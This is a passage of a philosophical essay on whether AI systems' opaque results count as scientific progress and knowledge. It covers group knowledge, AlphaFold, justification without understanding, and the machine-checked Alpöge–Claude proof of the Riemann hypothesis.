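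Another of her examples shows that a group may not know something even when its members could easily find it out. One Chicago police officer knows that a boy is missing. Another, who lives next door to the boy, knows that he left home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third has seen a child in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man. The officers could work out who the child probably was by talking to each other, but they haven't, so it would be strange to say that the police department knows. Hiller and Randall agree, and conclude that to know something, a group needs a structure that processes information for its purposes. They think that if a computer had combined the three reports and printed an alert, the department would have known even before anyone read it.

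*Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* argues against both Bird and Lackey. It holds that some group knowledge doesn't reduce to what the members know, but still depends on facts about them. Bird (2024) still defends an account based on what knowledge does in *Naturalized knowledge-first and the epistemology of groups*.

### Knowledge hidden inside AI models

If a group can know what none of its members knows, an AI model might contain a great deal of scientific knowledge that nobody can access. Stuart and Winters take this worry from Jonathan Birch's review of Bird's book. They say that, for all we know, much of science's progress is hidden in such models, and they find it telling that scientists aren't searching for it.

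In *Knowing Science, by Alexander Bird*, Birch (2023) examines Bird's reasons for thinking that science might not need humans at all, and argues against the idea that a group can know something that none of its members knows. Ross explains in another review that Bird also thinks the evidence in modern science, with its instruments and automated analysis, seldom includes reports of what anyone saw or heard.

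Bird requires knowledge to be socially accessible, which suggests a reply to the worry. Dr N.'s paper is in a library, where people can find and read it. A principle hidden in a network's weights is more like Dr Q.'s unpublished results. But Bird weakens this reply by saying that what matters is knowledge's capacity to play a part in a group's decisions, and that accessibility is only the main way it comes to play that part.

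Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* builds on this remark. It assumes that AlphaFold has implicitly learned a general principle of protein folding that no human knows or can find out, and argues that science nevertheless knows it. The principle could in theory be put into words. AlphaFold learned it from existing scientific data, and experiments have confirmed some of its predictions, though most remain untested. The principle also influences research, because the structures AlphaFold proposes help determine which drugs researchers investigate next.

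This is much more convincing for the predictions than for the principle. Researchers can read a predicted structure, compare it with other evidence and reject it. They can't do that with the principle, which produces claims but is not itself a claim. People's brains judge distance partly by comparing the slightly different images from their two eyes. This has always guided human action, but people did not know the geometry until somebody worked it out. A principle inside AlphaFold could likewise affect every decision in a laboratory without any person or group knowing it. The principle is also a little like the facts about the missing boy, because the information is somewhere in the organisation but not in a form that the organisation can combine with anything else it knows.

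### Progress for the people who use science

Dellsén thinks it is a mistake to look for progress only in the minds of scientists, individual or collective. He changes Bird's story so that every other scientist dies at the same time as Dr N., perhaps in a pandemic. Dr N.'s paper is still online and in libraries, where surviving members of the public can read it. The scientific community then has no members, so it can't know anything, but Dellsén thinks this is as clear a case of progress as Bird's original.

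He also describes the reverse case, in which researchers who work on a disease discover a quick and permanent cure but agree to keep it out of the journals because it would make the rest of their research pointless. If groups can know things, this group knows about the cure, since its members are hiding it because of what they know. What a community knows can therefore differ from what it publishes, and Dellsén concludes that Dr N.'s discovery is progress because it was published. If we defined a community's knowledge as whatever it has published, we could not explain the researchers' secrecy by what they know.

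Dellsén proposes that science progresses when changes in public information enable relevant members of society to improve their cognitive states. Information is public once someone has communicated it to an unrestricted audience, so a journal article can count even if the journal charges for access and nobody reads it. The proposal is compatible with any of the accounts. For example, a defender of the knowledge account could say that progress consists in making it possible for people to know more, whether or not they do.

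One of Dellsén's reasons is that nobody can say exactly who belongs to the scientific community. Suppose a result is progress only if most of the community accepts it, and opinion is evenly divided. Whether it is progress could then depend on whether we count a sceptical lab assistant as a scientist. Most definitions have unclear boundaries, but Dellsén objects that this boundary seems to have nothing to do with progress.

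Dellsén's main reason concerns the value of science. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $4.75 billion, and hardly anyone expected practical benefits that would justify the price. Dellsén asks why everyone else should pay if its discoveries were valuable only because they improved the minds of physicists. Even useful discoveries rarely help anyone until scientists tell other people about them. If scientists find that some people are genetically prone to a disease, doctors have to hear about it before they can help those people. Dellsén thinks pure research is also for the public, who can learn about it from teachers and others whose job is to explain science.

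This shows that communication matters, but not that progress consists in it. A surgeon's training consists in changes to the surgeon, but it is valuable mainly to patients. Scientific progress could also happen in scientists' minds and be valuable to everyone else because of what it leads to. We could also say that the researchers in Dellsén's story made enormous progress on the disease and then hid it, which is what makes their behaviour so bad. Dellsén doesn't rely much on such judgements. If our ordinary concept of progress focuses on scientists, he would rather change it to reflect what research ought to bring about.

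### Secret results and unreadable ones

Suppose an AI company's models find the cause of a disease, and the company's scientists understand the answer but don't publish it. On Dellsén's proposal, science has not yet progressed. But the company could use the result to make a drug and sell it to millions of patients, and it would have to tell only its own chemists. Society could then get a large practical benefit without any change in public information. Dellsén could answer that the drug is progress in medical practice, while medical science has gained nothing that anyone outside the company can build on. That seems right, but then practical benefits support his proposal less than he suggests.

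A company is harder to classify if it sells access to a model that answers scientific questions. The fee doesn't matter, since journals charge fees too. But an answer given to one customer isn't public until the customer publishes it, and the company hasn't communicated answers to questions nobody has asked. By contrast, the database of AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins is public.

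Now suppose that a company publishes everything, including a theory that only AI systems can read, like the theory of ageing imagined earlier. Anyone can download it, but Dellsén also requires that public information enable people to improve their cognitive states, and a file they can't read doesn't do that. His version of the Dr N. case has the same weakness. If the scientists who died were the only people trained in the field, the survivors can open the paper but may not be able to follow it.

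People might still benefit from the theory indirectly. An AI system could read it and tell a doctor which of two drugs will work for a patient. The doctor would gain knowledge and an ability, so publishing the theory could be progress on the knowledge and ability accounts. On the understanding account, it would add very little unless the system could also explain the theory to people. If AI systems used the theory only in their own research and people never learned any of the results, publishing it could be progress only if those systems were among the users who count.

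### AI systems as members of the scientific community

Dellsén leaves open whether the society for which science makes progress is the citizens of a country, all of humanity, or "something even more inclusive still". He pays special attention to people such as doctors, whose job is to use scientific information for everyone's benefit. An AI system that reads new research and designs treatments has a similar job. If doctors count because of what they do for patients, there is some reason to count the system too. Pure research is different because its benefit is supposed to be that people learn something. To count an AI system there, we would have to think that its learning something is good in itself, or good for the system.

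Heidari and Mohseni consider a broader argument for membership. They hold that scientific understanding belongs to a community, whose members generate, explain and criticise claims. This suggests that AI systems could be members if they can do these things. A university tests whether a doctoral student understands a theory by asking for explanations, raising objections and posing new cases. If an AI system does just as well, we need a further reason to deny that it understands. Stuart's claim that current systems aren't responsible for what they can do may be such a reason.

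Zakharova suggests that training a network resembles the way a scientist adjusts a theory until it fits the data, but the scientist can usually say why a particular change seemed worth trying, and AlphaFold can't. Zakharova therefore treats AlphaFold as part of a larger enterprise that has knowledge, rather than comparing it to an individual scientist. The comparison is easier to defend for AI systems that can write out an argument and revise it when someone finds a mistake.

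Whether AI systems can make discoveries is a slightly different question. Zakharova argues that a prediction can be scientific knowledge before anyone confirms it, provided that it comes from a known theory or mechanism. In 1846 astronomers inferred the existence of another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and some people would say that they had discovered Neptune before anyone saw it. But we wouldn't give Nobel Prizes to someone just for having a good record of predicting which future discoveries would deserve them. On this view, AlphaFold needs something like a theory of folding for its predictions to be more than lucky or well-practised guesses. Zakharova concludes that it has one because its predictions are accurate and there is evidence of a general principle to learn.

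Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if AI systems were members of the scientific community, the systems' understanding would not add to human understanding, which is what science should aim for. This reply does not depend on any limit to what AI systems can do. They argue that the understanding has to be human because science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. People who understand the world can predict what will happen, challenge what others tell them and decide together what to do. If only machines understood it, people might have great power over nature without being able to judge how to use it.

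However, some human ends, such as health, don't require human understanding. Heidari and Mohseni agree that doctors may use a treatment that works before anyone can explain it. Their argument is stronger for self-government, because people can't properly debate a policy if none of them can assess the reasons for it. This is a good reason for people to understand diseases and the climate, but a much weaker one for them to understand the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis.

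Heidari and Mohseni also think that understanding is valuable in its own right, as an achievement, and this does apply to pure mathematics. But if understanding is good regardless of who has it, an AI system's understanding would be good too. To favour humans, they would need to add that understanding is valuable only in certain kinds of being, perhaps conscious ones, and they don't argue for this.

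If only Japanese scientists understood a discovery, French scientists would still have something to learn, but nobody would conclude that science had stood still. Saying that French science serves French ends wouldn't change that. Heidari and Mohseni could answer that the French can learn from the Japanese, whereas people may be unable to learn what an AI system understands. This important difference explains why people would have lost something, but it doesn't show that science has gained nothing, unless we already assume that only human gains count.

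Heidari and Mohseni offer a separate reason for keeping people in charge of research. At present, AI systems don't answer to professional norms and have no reputations to lose if their claims turn out to be wrong. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this could change, because communities decide who can be a member and who can be responsible, and have changed their minds about both before. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny them either status. The two would still say that science should aim at human understanding, because they think science exists for human ends.

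Heidari and Mohseni's restriction to humans is reasonable if only people have a stake in the results of science. They explicitly set aside whether future AI systems might have goals that science ought to serve as well. If AI systems did have such goals, Dellsén's proposal would give them a claim to be among those for whom science makes progress, even if no person could understand what they had learned.

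## Whether a result can be justified when no one can follow it

Bird's knowledge account requires justification, whoever the knowers are, so a true prediction adds nothing to progress if nobody has good reason to believe it. Results that no one understands therefore count as progress only if people can be justified in believing them without being able to follow the process that produced them, which some philosophers doubt.

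### Why opacity might defeat justification

The argument against such results has four steps.

1. Scientists know a result only if they are justified in believing it.
2. If the result comes from some process, they are justified only if they can check everything about the process that bears on whether its output is right.
3. When a process is epistemically opaque, some of those things are unknown to the people using it. When it is essentially opaque, they cannot know them all.
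4. So nobody is justified in believing what an essentially opaque process produces, and nobody knows it.

The idea of opacity in the third step comes from Humphreys, but he did not draw this conclusion. According to Buijsman and Durán, he thought computers had made it impossible to keep judging scientific methods only by what human minds can do.

Results from neural networks seem harder to justify than results from the simulations Humphreys had in mind. Boge argues in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that networks are opaque in an additional way. Nobody can follow every step of a large climate simulation, but its programmers know which equations they put in. With a network, people may not know what it has learned from the data. Boge mainly asks whether AI can give us understanding, but his point also affects justification. Scientists trust a simulation partly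 because it starts from laws of physics that are supported by independent evidence, and the users of a network may have no such laws to rely on.

The second step is the weakest because it would rule out far too much. Boge and his co-author Paul Grünke found that measuring instruments in particle physics are partly opaque too. Even the manufacturers only partly understand how their devices work, and rely on rules of thumb and practical experience for the rest. The uncertainty grows when devices from several manufacturers have to work together. Physicists estimate these uncertainties and reduce them where they can, but don't eliminate them. If justification required checking everything, physicists would know almost nothing from their measurements. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that scientists working without AI also draw conclusions that might be wrong.

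Zakharova describes a trilemma in which we must deny that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, accept that predictions can be scientific knowledge without any established principle behind them, or accept that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. Zakharova takes the last option.

The second step depends on internalism, the view that a belief is justified only by reasons the believer has access to. Externalists think a belief can be justified just because it comes from a reliable source, as when someone reads the temperature off a good thermometer. Durán and Nico Formanek applied externalism to computers in 2018. On their view, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a computer's output if the computation is reliable. They don't have to know its inner workings, but they need evidence that it is reliable, and a high score on a test is only part of that evidence.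 Durán (2025) divides the evidence into three kinds: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes through which a community comes to regard it as reliable.

This is a better standard than checking everything, but it is incomplete. Buijsman and Durán concede that computational reliabilism does not specify how to combine the different kinds of evidence or, more importantly, how to work out the range of cases in which a model is reliable.

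### Using AI only to suggest hypotheses

Scientists can avoid the problem if they use an opaque system only to get ideas. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which people test it. If a hypothesis passes its tests, it does not matter that it came to someone in a dream, and some philosophers say the same of one that came from a neural network.

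The clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature, and they suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know how. In 2021 a group of mathematicians and AI researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, much better than chance, so some connection probably existed. The group measured how strongly each input affected the network's accuracy and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians used those three to guess a formula, constructed knots that violated it, and proved a revised version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so people can accept the theorem without trusting the network.

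A 2018 study similarly used a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers found that three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. Geophysicists could then add those quantities to their theories and test the theories as usual.

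But suppose a town near the earthquake has to decide tonight whether to evacuate. The network's forecast is now the claim that needs justifying, and the town can't wait for a better theory. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) ask more generally when AI in astronomy is a tool for exploring and when it is part of the evidence.

AlphaFold's predictions are often part of the evidence for a protein's structure. According to Boge, biologists have determined roughly 300,000 protein structures by experiment, while AI has predicted more than 200 million. If biologists used predictions only to decide what to measure next, they would know almost none of these structures. So the distinction between discovery and justification helps defend the theorem about knots, but not a prediction that people want to believe without testing it by experiment.

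### Trusting experts and relying on machines

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that modern research requires testimony. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to depend on one another because no single person could have done the whole experiment. He concluded that it is sometimes more rational to rely on an expert than to think for oneself.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks AI breaks this arrangement. Most philosophers who write about the arrangement hold that scientists need to trust one another, not just rely on one another, and that we can trust only agents who can be held accountable. A physicist who doesn't understand the detector can trust a colleague who does. If a network is essentially opaque, no colleague understands everything it has learned, so the physicist has nobody to trust in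 this way.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that it is enough for researchers to have established the network's reliability by experiment and for us to be able to trust that they did the tests properly, even if there is no one we can trust to understand the network. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold 2. *Foundation models for research* (2025) similarly reserves trust for people and their organisations and speaks only of relying on AI models, so that it stays clear who is responsible.

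Heidari and Mohseni object that a human expert can be questioned, contested and held accountable. But they concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They argue that science should also aim at understanding, and a defender of the knowledge account doesn't have to agree.

Still, being able to question an expert can affect what we know. Suppose a radiologist and a network are each right about 95% of scans, and both report a tumour. A colleague asks the radiologist what she saw, she points to a shadow, and the colleague recognises it as a fold in the patient's gown. The question has exposed a mistake about this patient, whereas for the network we have only its average accuracy over many patients. This difference matters especially when a mistake would do serious harm. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that in high-stakes cases the use of AI undermines doctors' knowledge, even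 though the systems are often very accurate.

However, questioning an expert catches only some of their mistakes. If the network were right 99.9% of the time and the radiologist still 95%, most patients would be better off with the network. Accountability doesn't decisively favour the radiologist either, because on Ortmann's view people remain accountable for the tests. Ortmann's reply leaves open how far those test results generalise.

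### Outside the tested range

A network's test results are evidence of its accuracy only on cases like those tested. Suppose a network predicts whether chemical compounds will dissolve in water. Chemists test it on 10,000 compounds, all with fewer than 50 atoms, and it gets 9,900 right. The chemists can be confident that its accuracy on compounds of this kind is within about 0.2 percentage points of 99%.

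They then use it on 1,000 new compounds, of which 900 are small and 100 have 50 atoms or more. It gets about 891 of the small compounds right and about 50 of the large ones, which is no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is still 94%, which might not alarm anyone. If all 1,000 compounds had been large, it would have been right about 500 times. Testing another million small compounds would not have revealed that it fails on large ones.

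Something similar happened in climate science. In 2018 researchers trained a network to do part of the work of a climate model, using examples from a more detailed physical model that takes much longer to run. The network did very well on test cases. But Buijsman and Durán report that it lost its accuracy when the sea surface became more than 4 degrees Celsius warmer than in its training data, and climate researchers need predictions for this kind of warming. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes the problem to the network's failure to represent the physical processes that connect the climate variables. Later networks may do better, but accuracy at today's temperatures would not by itself be a reason to expect accuracy in a warmer climate.

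Duede (2022) accordingly holds that past success alone does not justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. There must also be some reason to expect new cases to resemble the old ones. For AlphaFold 2, there is a fairly good reason. Many proteins consist of several domains, parts that fold more or less independently, and biologists think they have already seen nearly every shape a single domain can take. A new protein is therefore unlikely to be very different from everything in the training data. The same reasoning suggests caution with proteins that can fold in more than one way, which AlphaFold 2 has had trouble with. It can also accurately predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain would never take that shape without the iron-containing molecule it carries.

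A network's design can also give scientists a reason to trust its results. AlphaFold 2's designers built in some geometry, such as the rule that the distance between two atoms can't be greater than the length of a detour through a third. They also had it compare each protein with its evolutionary relatives, which tend to fold in similar ways. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that fitting a network's design to what scientists know about a subject gives them some reason to think the network has learned patterns that will hold in new cases. Further evidence could overturn that reason, and a general-purpose network that merely predicts well doesn't provide it.

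Both reasons depend on people knowing something about proteins in general, though not how AlphaFold reaches its answer or why the protein folds as it does. Random sampling is the exception. If biologists picked 1,000 of the 200 million predictions at random, measured those proteins, and found 990 of the predictions correct, they could be confident that about 99% of the whole collection was correct, without knowing anything about what makes proteins alike. But they would have to be able to measure whichever proteins came up, so this method can't be used for predictions that nobody can check yet, such as those about the climate in 2100.

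### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

There may be a more general reason to expect a successful network to keep succeeding. Many philosophers believe that scientific theories are approximately true, because otherwise it would be a miracle that they predict so well. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024), Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel ask whether the same reasoning applies to AlphaFold.

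The simplest version of the argument contains a mistake about probability. Even if approximately true theories are much more likely to succeed than others, a successful theory may still probably not be approximately true. Suppose an approximately true theory has a 90% chance of succeeding, and any other theory has a 10% chance. If only one theory in 100 is approximately true, then out of 1,000 theories, nine approximately true ones and 99 others will succeed on average. A successful theory then has only about an 8% chance of being approximately true.

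A better version uses the share of theories that succeed to estimate how many are true. If 30% of theories succeed, and the chances of success are still 90% and 10%, then 25% of theories must be approximately true:

(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are then approximately true. Of these, 225 succeed, as do 75 of the other 750. So 225 of the 300 successful theories, or 75%, are approximately true.

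For AI, Rowbottom and colleagues replace "approximately true" with "accurately represents its target", because a network contains no sentences that could be true in the ordinary way. They argue that a network can represent things in the same sense that many naturalistic philosophers think brains do. They conclude that if the argument works for theories, it also works for AI systems, but they point out that someone who finds the AI version absurd could reject both versions for that reason.

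The weak point is the assumed 10% chance that a network succeeds without representing its target accurately. Training adjusts millions of weights until a network's answers fit the data, so a network might be much more likely than a theory to succeed for the wrong reasons. The network trained on a shop's clocks, for example, used a pendulum's weight to predict its timing, and this worked well inside the shop. If we raise the 10% to 25% and keep the other figures the same, only about 8% of networks represent their targets accurately, and a successful network has a 23% chance of being one of them.

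Rowbottom and colleagues could reply that they are interested in systems that make many successful *novel* predictions, which are harder to get by luck. They also insist that training explains only how we came to have a successful network, and that we still need to explain why it succeeds. They are right, but the clock network's use of weight, which correlates with length in that shop, would completely explain its success. Novel predictions help only if they are new in the relevant way, such as predictions about clocks from other shops.

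A follow-up, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), argues only that predictive success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", which are like representations but need not be about anything. It applies the idea to the weather forecasting system GraphCast. This weaker conclusion is easier to accept, but it gives a forecaster less reason to rely on GraphCast in weather unlike any in its record.

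Experiments on the network itself are more informative than either argument. Boge describes a study in which physicists trained a network to separate collisions that produced known particles from those that produced new ones. Physicists do this partly by inferring the masses of short-lived particles. When the researchers statistically removed the information about those masses from the data, the network failed. This suggests, without anyone having to follow the whole computation, that the network had been relying on the same masses that physicists use. That is a good reason to expect it to work on new collisions.

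### Checks that need no understanding

Scientists have several ways to check a result that they can't explain, and some are much stronger than others.

A formal proof checker provides the strongest justification for a result no one can follow. It checks every step, so the proof's origin doesn't matter and nobody has to estimate how often the system that wrote it is right. A theorem about all whole numbers also covers numbers far larger than anyone has tried. The checker could still have a fault, or the formal statement might not mean what mathematicians think it means. To rule out the second problem, someone has to understand the statement, though not the proof.

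Replication is a weaker justification, but it applies to claims about nature. If several groups run careful trials of a vaccine and it protects people each time, they can know that it works without knowing how. Repeating a trial guards against chance and carelessness, but not against a mistake that every group makes, such as using the same faulty test for infection. The results also may not carry over to people unlike the volunteers. Space engineers who can weigh and test a component designed by AI are in a better position, because they can test the object that will fly.

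Predictive success is the weakest of the three justifications when people use it to support a prediction they haven't checked. The proof checker and the vaccine trial test the claim in question, but a predictor's record shows only how often its other answers were right, so people have to infer that the next one is probably right.

AI systems could check each other to make up for this, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in 10,000. But if the second system also makes half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same data, both will be wrong on one question in 200, which is 50 times as often. A third system trained on the same data might add almost no further evidence.

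Heidari and Mohseni therefore want a check on AI that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked, and they think that for now this requires human understanding. They are right that the check should be independent, but a proof checker is independent of the AI that wrote the proof, and a vaccine trial is independent of the AI that designed the vaccine. The people who run these checks have to understand the checks, but not why the theorem is true or how the vaccine works.

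### Where understanding is still needed

The argument from opacity therefore fails as a general objection to the knowledge account. People can be justified in believing that a theorem is true if a sound checker has verified it, that a treatment works if it has passed good trials, or that a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold is correct if AlphaFold has often been right about structures of that kind. In each case somebody has to understand what the claim means and what the check covers, but everyone else can rely on that person, as Hardwig's physicists relied on each other.

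Understanding a subject becomes more important as people move further from what they have tested. If the theory of ageing imagined earlier had made 10,000 correct predictions about mice, biologists would be justified in believing its next prediction about similar mice, even if none of them could read the theory. But before relying on its prediction that a drug will extend human lives, they would need either a trial in humans or some understanding of why people would age like mice.

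## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics

A proof covers every case its theorem mentions, unlike a predictive model's track record, which covers only the cases tested so far. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that a theorem is true without understanding why. An unexplained theorem may still seem to lack something other than reliability. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about what that is since 1976, when the four color theorem became the first famous conjecture proved with a computer's help.

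### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by contradiction. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, but could not contain any of them. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements, far too much work for anyone to repeat by hand.

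The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem has changed what "proof" means. Mathematicians could survey a traditional proof, meaning they could read and check the whole argument, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. Mathematicians accepted it because they believed that the machine and its program worked, which is an empirical belief, like a physicist's belief that a detector works.

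Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician who earns enormous respect by proving many theorems in the ordinary way. Simon then starts to claim that he has checked proofs too long to write out, and the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko agreed that people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon. But in both cases mathematicians rely on a source instead of following an argument.

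In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston attributed the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem to people's desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Thurston saw a mathematician's job as advancing human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems as only one way to do it.

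Thurston had learned this from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was solving all its open problems. He thought plenty was left to do. But he had written up his results in a style few people could absorb, and other mathematicians had wanted understanding more than a collection of answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought about them, and the field grew.

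In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proof removed most of the remaining doubts about the computer's work but did little to address Thurston's complaint, since it still goes through hundreds of cases.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum is finite, and a standard method extends it to almost all other complex numbers *s*. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If a zero had real part 0.6, the number of primes up to *x* would differ from the expected number by roughly *x*⁰·⁶ instead of *x*⁰·⁵. For primes up to 10²⁰, that is an error of about a trillion instead of ten billion, ignoring some smaller factors.

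Alpöge described his work with Claude in a short note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October 2026 with a result OpenAI had just announced, and ends less than six weeks later. He had planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then did most of the leading, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

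The argument adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at every solution, there are at most four solutions. The whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge expected that number to astonish other mathematicians.

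So Alpöge could explain the strategy but couldn't provide a proof that people could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at an English version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge released the Lean code and, as Maier notes, a four-page announcement.

### Checking the proof

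In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain why they needed only one day to certify the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof itself.

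Rubinstein (2026), a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean code consists of 175,187 files and proves five theorems, which cover the original Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version about related functions. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran a checker independent of Lean's own on all 1,484,729 definitions and statements that the theorems rely on.

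Tymoczko could still say that people know the theorem partly by experiment, since they have to trust computers. But the experiment is now much better than it was in 1976. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Rubinstein, like Andrew Sutherland at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. But the checkers are ordinary programs that other people wrote, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks without Claude.

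On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. According to Rubinstein, it has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and it passed all of his checks the next day. Alpöge had correctly guessed that most of the original proof's length was unnecessary. But a shorter formal proof isn't always easier to understand, and Sernau and his colleagues seem to have recognised this, since their readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

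### How much of the proof people could explain

By early December, mathematicians could explain the outline of the proof but not its central step. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts. The first shows that certain sums over the primes stay below about √*x* throughout ranges that start arbitrarily far out, such as from 10⁴ to 10⁶. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push those sums above that limit, so no such zero exists. The third rules out zeros with real part less than 1/2, because each would have a symmetric partner with real part greater than 1/2.

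The last two parts use well-understood methods, and computers have checked them separately, taking the first part as an assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part.

Rubinstein has tried to explain that part too. With help from three AI systems, he wrote a guide in the style of traditional number theory, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims in familiar terms. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so specialists could say fairly precisely which parts of the argument they couldn't yet explain.

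Other mathematicians' comments from late November are consistent with this. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and leading advocate of Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded in to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

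It isn't clear how much there is to discover in the proof. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that nobody has yet found a new kind of mathematics in it, and compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's search through millions of moves. Zador is not a mathematician and produced the atlas by automatic analysis. Alpöge, who knows the argument much better, describes one of its starting ideas as new and shocking. If he is right, the proof contains at least one idea that people can learn from, however much of the rest is brute force.

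Williams also describes a rival proof that nobody has certified, a draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Other mathematicians were still working through it in late November. People can follow Masullo's reasoning, which they can't fully do with Claude's proof, but only Claude's is known to be correct. If the two arguments turn out to be equally good, mathematicians will probably learn more from Masullo's, although Claude's settled the question.

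### Other results of 2026

The length of a proof's formal version does not show how well people understand the proof. Anthropic has also produced a 13-million-line Lean version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. SiliconANGLE reports that an AI model completed it in 11 days, although mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Number theorists had already understood Wiles's argument for decades, and most of the lines fill in steps that a human expert would skip.

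The Jacobian counterexample, which Tao explained quickly, is at the other extreme. Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, so the formula had some structure for people to discover. It also helped that the formula is short, because a mathematician can rewrite a short formula in different ways until a pattern appears. This is much harder with a proof that fills 175,187 files.

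By Williams's count, OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 706 significant results, and people understand some far better than others. In a passage shared by theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and told Lee that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in the release and checked that they were consistent, but says he didn't understand any of them.

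These reports show that some of the papers were badly written, but not that nobody could understand their ideas. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result from the same release, so at least one mathematician had learned something from it almost immediately. In the same month, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim than the Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros some fixed distance from the edges of the strip in which they must lie. Human experts had unpacked that proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

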